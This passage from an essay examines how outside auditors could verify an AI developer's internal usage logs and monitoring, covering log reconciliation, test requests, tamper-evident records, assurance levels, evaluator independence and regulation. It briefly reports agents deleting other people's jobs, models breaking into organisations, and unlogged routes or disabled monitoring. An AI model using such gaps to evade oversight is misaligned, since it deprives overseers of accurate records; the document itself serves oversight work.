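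The servers' entries might show which machines sent those requests. If they all came from one machine, it probably has a direct connection to the model that bypasses the log. If they came from machines across the cluster but stop on 9 June, the logging program may have been failing unnoticed until then. In the worst case, somebody may have deleted the records, and she would look for signs that they once existed, such as gaps in the numbering. Whatever the cause, she would have to report that the company hasn't met criterion 1 on the research cluster. She should judge how serious the failure is by route rather than by the total, because anyone trying to hide their use will choose a route that leaves no record.

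The deductions need testing too. Real requests could most easily go unnoticed among the health checks, because relabelling 88,480 real requests as health checks would close the whole gap and add less than 3% to the health-check count. The examiner could sample the health checks and confirm that each contains the standard test prompt and came from the program that runs them.

Equal totals wouldn't prove that the log is complete either. If the logging program missed 88,480 requests and recorded another 88,480 twice, the totals would still match. A better test is to give each request an identification number on the server and match the server's list to the log entry by entry, which a computer can do for all 44 million requests.

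The servers' count also has to be independent of the log. If one engineer can edit both, a match between them proves little.

Neither count would include a copy of the model running on a machine that isn't on the list of servers. To look for one, she could compare the company's total computing time with the time it can explain. With 20,000 AI chips, a 30-day month has 14.4 million chip-hours. If the company attributes 11.2 million to training, 2.3 million to serving models and 780,000 to idle time and repairs, 120,000 are unexplained. That is 0.8% of the total, enough to keep about 20 machines with eight chips each running all month. Most of the unexplained time will be bookkeeping errors. Someone could also run a model inside a job labelled as training, so she would want to inspect a sample of those jobs.

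Outsiders already ask Anthropic questions of this kind. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered which period, models and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. An auditor would call this a question about the population, because she can't interpret the three incidents without knowing what larger set of runs the 141,006 came from.

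### Test requests

The auditor can also test the log by making requests herself and checking whether they appear in it. The company has listed 12 routes, so she sends five requests through each, 60 in all, each containing a unique phrase. She finds 55 of them in the log. The missing five all went through the same research notebook, which is consistent with the gap on the research cluster.

She needs only a few requests per route, because software that fails to log one request on a route will usually fail to log them all. If the failures were random, she would learn much less from 60 requests, since even if all 60 were logged, the software could still be losing nearly 5% of records. She should also send some requests at busy times, when a logging program is most likely to drop entries.

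The tests should include settings that have caused gaps in records or monitoring. At Anthropic, one flag turned off alert records along with the filters, and agents started with permission checks off were not monitored at all. The examiner would therefore send requests with each special flag on and check whether the records still arrive.

To test criterion 3, she starts an agent, has it start a second, and has the second start a third. The third agent's records should lead back to her. If they show only "research-agent-07", she asks the company to find the responsible person and notes how long it takes. The company might find the person in a minute using another system, or it might discover that 40 people share the agent's login.

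These tests can't cover a route that nobody told her about. She can look for such routes by asking the network team which machines can connect to the inference servers and comparing that list with the 12 routes.

### The people who run the log

Criterion 4 is about people like the administrators who can switch off an alert rule. The auditor asks for a list of everyone who can write to the log, delete from it, change how long it keeps entries or stop it from recording. Suppose the list has 14 people, and five of them also use the models for research. Those five could tamper with the record of their own use, so the company fails the criterion unless something prevents them from doing so.

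One remedy is to send each entry straight to storage where entries can be added but not changed, run by a team that doesn't use the models. Another is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match, which the auditor can detect by recalculating them. She should also keep her own copy of a recent fingerprint, because an administrator with full control could otherwise replace every fingerprint from the altered entry onwards undetected.

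She would also ask one of the 14 to try to delete a test record while she watches. The attempt should fail and leave its own entry.

Fingerprints protect only the entries the software recorded. An administrator who stops the log for an hour and restarts it leaves the chain of fingerprints unbroken, so the auditor still needs to compare the log with the servers.

### Repeating the reviews

The monitoring software flagged 400 sessions during the year. For criterion 6, the auditor picks 45 at random and compares the date of each alert with the date somebody recorded an outcome. She also checks the reporting lines as of that date, because people change managers. She finds three exceptions. Two cases took longer than ten working days, and in one the reviewer was the user's own manager.

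Then she reviews the 45 sessions herself, following the company's written instructions and recording her own outcomes without looking at the reviewer's. She would have passed on four sessions for investigation that the reviewer closed as harmless. At that rate, about 36 of the year's 400 would be in doubt, although a sample of 45 allows only a rough estimate.

The four disagreements aren't exceptions under criterion 6, which only sets a time limit and specifies who may review. They may have arisen because the reviewer was careless or because the instructions are vague. If she takes the instructions to mean "escalate anything unusual" and he takes them to mean "escalate anything that targets an outside system", they will disagree however careful both are.

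She would also want to know how much the software discards before a person sees it. According to thezvi, a second stage that filters out false alarms cut them by a factor of about 185 in some of Anthropic's own tests, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alerts. With management's permission, the auditor could plant 40 invented examples of misuse. If the first stage flags 34 and the second passes 15 of those to a person, the company has caught 38% of them, though counting only the first stage would give 85%.

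### Completeness, integrity and propriety

Auditors already have methods for all of these tests. They can test completeness by comparing two lists, and integrity by checking who can change the records. An auditor who found no serious gaps could give an opinion that the developer's usage records were complete and unaltered in all material respects, but she could not conclude that no improper use had occurred.

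Accountants may report on staff conduct, since the AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016) lists behaviour as a permitted subject, with compliance with laws and human resource practices as examples. But criterion 8 is an obstacle, because there is no objective test of a proper purpose.

An engineer might ask an unreleased model to find a way into a hospital's network. The same prompts could be part of his job if the hospital has hired the developer to test its defences, or preparation for a crime if it hasn't. An auditor can resolve this case fairly easily by asking for the hospital's written permission. But a senior executive might ask the strongest model how to win a dispute with the board, or a researcher might ask it to write the most persuasive case for dropping a safety test. Some people would call these requests ordinary work and others an abuse of exclusive access, and no document on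 file would settle the disagreement.

With agents, it can also be unclear whose conduct is in question. The Anthropic employee whose agents deleted other people's jobs had given them an open-ended task and hadn't asked them to delete anything. One auditor might blame him for giving agents that much freedom on a sensitive cluster, and another might blame the old instructions.

Before commissioning an examination, a company could measure how often reviewers disagree when they apply the proposed criteria. It could give two reviewers the same 100 sessions and ask whether each session that targeted an outside system had permission on file, then whether each session was proper. If the reviewers agreed on 98 sessions for the first question and 74 for the second, only the first would be suitable as a criterion.

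The company could replace "proper" with a list of forbidden acts, such as targeting outside systems without permission or looking up a colleague's private data. Software can search every record for each listed act, so the auditor doesn't have to depend on a small sample. Anthropic did something similar when it searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives it credit for publishing the definitions it used.

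However, a search that finds nothing supports a claim only about the listed acts. If the company presented its list as a definition of improper use, a list that left out the executive's dispute with the board would fail the completeness test. The software will also miss some listed acts, particularly when the user knows the rules.

A better objection is that auditors already judge vague standards. They decide whether a company's estimate of its bad debts is reasonable, and DSA auditors decide whether a platform's measures are proportionate. Accountants can judge bad debts consistently because they share decades of rules and examples. AI developers don't yet have a similar body of rules and examples for internal use. They could start to build one by publishing decided cases, with names removed, that show what they treated as improper and why. In ten years, two auditors might agree on 95 of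 the 100 sessions.

Until then, an accountant could give an opinion that the records were complete, that a second person had approved every session with safeguards removed, and that staff had followed up each match against a published list of forbidden acts. Findings under Section 215 also have to be objective, so she could report that 212 sessions targeted outside systems and that 209 of them had permission on file, but not that she had read 60 sessions and thought they all looked fine.

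### Staff privacy and trade secrets

The prompts in the log are sensitive because staff sometimes use a work login to ask models about their health, pay and managers. The log also contains the developer's research plans and model training methods, which competitors would pay for.

The auditor can do much of the work without reading any prompts. She needs only identification numbers, times and clusters to compare the records with the servers, and the login and model version to check approvals. She writes the test requests herself. The company could keep the text of prompts in separate storage and give her the rest of each record. It can also store a fingerprint of each prompt in the main log, so that she can check that nobody has edited any prompt she asks to see.

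The auditor has to read prompts to repeat the reviews, but she could do this on the company's premises, on a machine that can't copy anything out, and only for the 45 sessions in her sample. Staff should know in advance that an outsider may read flagged sessions. If they don't, some will feel deceived, and in some countries the company might be breaking the law. Staff who know this may also use a personal account for private matters, which is probably good for everyone.

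A pilot in which Anthropic let outside researchers study data on how people use its models is a precedent for searches of the whole log. The raw conversations and all the computing stayed on Anthropic's servers, and no outside researcher saw the conversations. Anthropic could object to the findings only on grounds of user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, or accuracy. An auditor could similarly write the questions and receive counts and summaries.

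The company's own software would produce the summaries, so an auditor who never sees the underlying text can't tell whether a summary left something out. She could run a few test sessions to check that they appear in the counts, and ask to read a few original records chosen at random. Reading so few would be a small intrusion, but a developer might still refuse if any of them concerned an unreleased model.

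A detailed report on the tests could help someone evade monitoring. Anthropic described the simplest ways to disable its monitoring only in an unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. An auditor's table of tests and results would raise the same problem, because any employee or agent that read the row for the research notebook would learn which route left no record in June.

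## Could outsiders rely on a report about internal model use?

Suppose the AI developer with 2,000 staff publishes an auditor's favourable opinion on its usage records. Before relying on it, a customer or regulator would want to know how much the auditor checked, what she took on the company's word and who paid her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for the first two questions and discusses the third at length.

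### An audit of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security, and to judge their practices against laws, industry norms and the companies' own policies. The audits would examine each company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would cover internal deployment, because a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it.

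The mistake they most want to prevent is one they call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but readers take her finding as true of the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions.
- Someone changes a setting after the audit.
- Several parts are safe separately but unsafe together.
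- The company protects its product well and its research systems badly.

The first and last of these could easily happen with a SOC 2 report whose boundary leaves out the research cluster.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that would get more work under the proposal, including METR, AIUC, and the evaluators Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper says its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

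### Four levels of assurance

Accountants distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor must accept without checking.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells her is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
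| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | The company isn't actively deceiving her, and her samples are representative | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
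| 4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought that, with significant investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. Level 1 already existed, and they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, so much of its evidence came from Anthropic.

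### Usage records on this scale

The examination of usage records described in the previous section would mostly produce level 2 evidence, because the auditor would test the log directly and the work would take months. But a level 2 audit also covers the company's broader safety practices, such as how it decides to release a model, so the developer shouldn't advertise a favourable opinion on the records alone as a level 2 audit.

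The auditor would still have to trust that the company had listed all its models and server clusters, that nobody had altered the servers' counts, and that engineers had given their real reasons for using a model. Brundage and colleagues say that level 2 can't detect "shadow" systems or long-running concealment.

At level 3, auditors account for the company's computing power, but the paper's example conclusion is that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. A threshold meant to catch large training runs would probably miss the unexplained computing time in the previous section's example. Only level 4 is supposed to detect small hidden jobs like this, including systems with their safeguards removed.

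How much this matters depends on who is misusing the model. If an engineer is using it to break into other companies, his managers have reason to help the auditor catch him, so it is fair to assume the company is honest. If readers are worried about a few senior insiders, like those Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, that assumption fails. Anyone who controls the logging system can defeat any test that depends on it, so the report should say who controls it and which evidence came from outside their control.

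Brundage and colleagues conclude that financial audits also have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that a new auditing regime should either state which kinds of deception it doesn't cover or fund unusually deep access. An accountant reporting on usage records could state those limits immediately.

Her report would also go out of date. The developer might add a thirteenth route to its models a week after she tested the other twelve. The paper suggests that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. For usage records, those conditions could include the lists of routes and models and the names of the people who can alter the log.

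### The company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor who upsets a client may lose next year's work, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The paper's main example is Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had an interest in keeping both kinds of work, and sometimes audited work it had helped to design.

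A common safeguard is to limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. In other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. Frontier AI has few developers to audit, and a firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. A large accounting firm would be far below the limit, but it might also want to sell consulting to a developer it audits or build products on that developer's models.

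Someone other than the developer could pay the auditor, and the paper lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-stakes sectors as options. Insurers look promising because they lose money if the auditor is too lenient. However, an insurer would care about staff use only if it could lead to a claim, and an executive who used an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre their board might never cause one. The paper doesn't recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence about how well they work. It expressed hope for progress by the end of 2026, but developers still choose their evaluators.

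The best argument for relying on outsiders paid by the developer is that self-assessment is worse. US aviation regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In internal surveys the paper cites, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A paid outsider can at least leave when the engagement ends. Facebook's second assessor reported serious gaps even though Facebook was paying it, but the FTC could remove that assessor. No regulator has that power over an AI developer's evaluators.

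### Who knows enough to do it?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms understand controls and evidence, but that neither is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. She runs an assurance firm that sells this work, but her argument still applies fairly well to usage records.

| Possible auditor | Suited to | Main weakness |
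|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Testing whether the log is complete and who can change it; giving an opinion under established standards | May not know all the ways a request can reach a model |
| Security certifier | Access rights, protection of logs, the company's own routines for checking them | A certificate reveals few of the results |
| AI evaluation group | Judging what an agent did and whether monitoring software would notice | Few staff, and no licensing body or routine inspection of its work |
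| Mixed team with one lead auditor | All of these | The lead answers for work she may not fully understand |

Accounting firms' limited AI expertise matters less here than it would in an examination of a model's abilities. An accountant can find that 87,000 records are missing from the research cluster without knowing whether a model can design a pathogen. She does need an engineer who can spot an unlisted route to the model. Penetration testers would be good at this because they look for ways around a control instead of checking that it exists. But the paper warns that a tester's failure to find a way in is weak evidence that a better-funded attacker would fail too.

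Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, with roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. They propose mixed teams in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and hires specialists for parts of it. They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Accountants have peer review, which is slow, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

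### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access could help. Evaluators used to test a model shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise while only staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment.

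Anthropic has gone further so far. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give METR this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. This resembles level 2 with a longer engagement but falls short of the full access that level 3 requires.

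OpenAI announced four narrower pilots in November.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, including during internal use |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception |

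The subjects of the pilots come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from Apollo's and Transluce's announcements. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, based on a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise.

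The stated subjects of outside assessments at OpenAI all concern what the models do. Apollo will look at internal use to find out whether a model is undermining its developers, which wouldn't cover an engineer who persuades an obedient model to attack a hospital. METR's work at Anthropic could cover staff conduct more easily, because Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but METR would have to choose to look at it.

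The six evaluators have far more time than a certifier, although Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Their four months of work come to roughly 500 working days, compared with 27 for the longest initial ISO 27001 audit in IT Governance's table. An accountant who could use 50 of those 500 days on usage records would probably get through most of the tests in the previous section, but the evaluators have chosen to use their time on models.

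An embedded evaluator can still be paid by the developer it evaluates. Anthropic directly funds the work of another evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, which would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still control access.

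### Reports that outsiders can't read

A developer has good reasons to keep parts of a report private, such as protecting trade secrets in staff prompts, but it could cite the same reasons to hide a bad result. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but later reported that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations.

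Anthropic now gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third, which adds the employee-like access. Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

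This right is valuable because an evaluator who has read the full text can tell readers whether the redactions were reasonable, which they can't judge for themselves. It doesn't help with evidence that was never included in the report. In its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how staff use models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

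Apollo can publish its own conclusions about OpenAI and explain the limits of its work, but OpenAI can restrict how much supporting evidence it publishes. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of these reasons led OpenAI to withhold something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

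A public report on usage records could omit most of the sensitive detail and still be informative. It could give the criteria, the number of routes and models covered, the systems left out and why, the share of records missing, and the number of people who could alter the log. The developer would have to publish the criteria anyway for the accountant to release her report to the public. The developer could close a gap before the auditor described it. The full report would go to the board and, in some cases, a regulator, as the paper recommends.

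### Laws and the White House accord

As of December 2026, none of the main instruments clearly requires an outside audit of how staff use models. California comes closest to providing the elements of such a requirement.

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. The laws don't require developers to have audits, according to *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm summary on Mondaq, although an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading on this point. The laws regulate the auditors, who must register with the state from 2029. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit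 in the past 12 months. SB 813 also creates a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations".

These laws cover audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, so they cover an audit of usage records only if another law requires a control on staff use. California's SB 53, from 2025, could be such a law, because it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If a developer relied on logging to meet that duty, an audit of the log would probably be covered. An audit of a log kept to catch employees reading a colleague's private data probably wouldn't be, because that isn't a catastrophic risk.

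After the laws, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing the state-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies. The verifiers would work under rules the developer hadn't written, which would address much of the objection that developers choose their own evaluators.

Illinois SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. An audit would cover usage records only if keeping them is one of the duties the developer is audited against.

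The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to get independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In January 2026, Meta and Chinese developers were among those that hadn't signed. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the code is about evaluating models, including after release, so an evaluator could apparently do everything it requires without reading any logs of staff use.

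The broadest promise by the developers themselves is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six AI companies signed in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of its board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the controls should monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models and ensure that models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways".

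The quoted text doesn't clearly cover an engineer who deliberately has a model break into another company's network, because the model is doing what its user intended. A developer could read the wording more broadly and count its usage log among the controls, since it would use the log to notice a model doing something unintended. The external evaluator would then have to assess whether the log works, but the text doesn't require this broader reading.

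Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, so it may treat assessments of selected models as enough to meet those commitments.

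Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's approach as self-policing. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.
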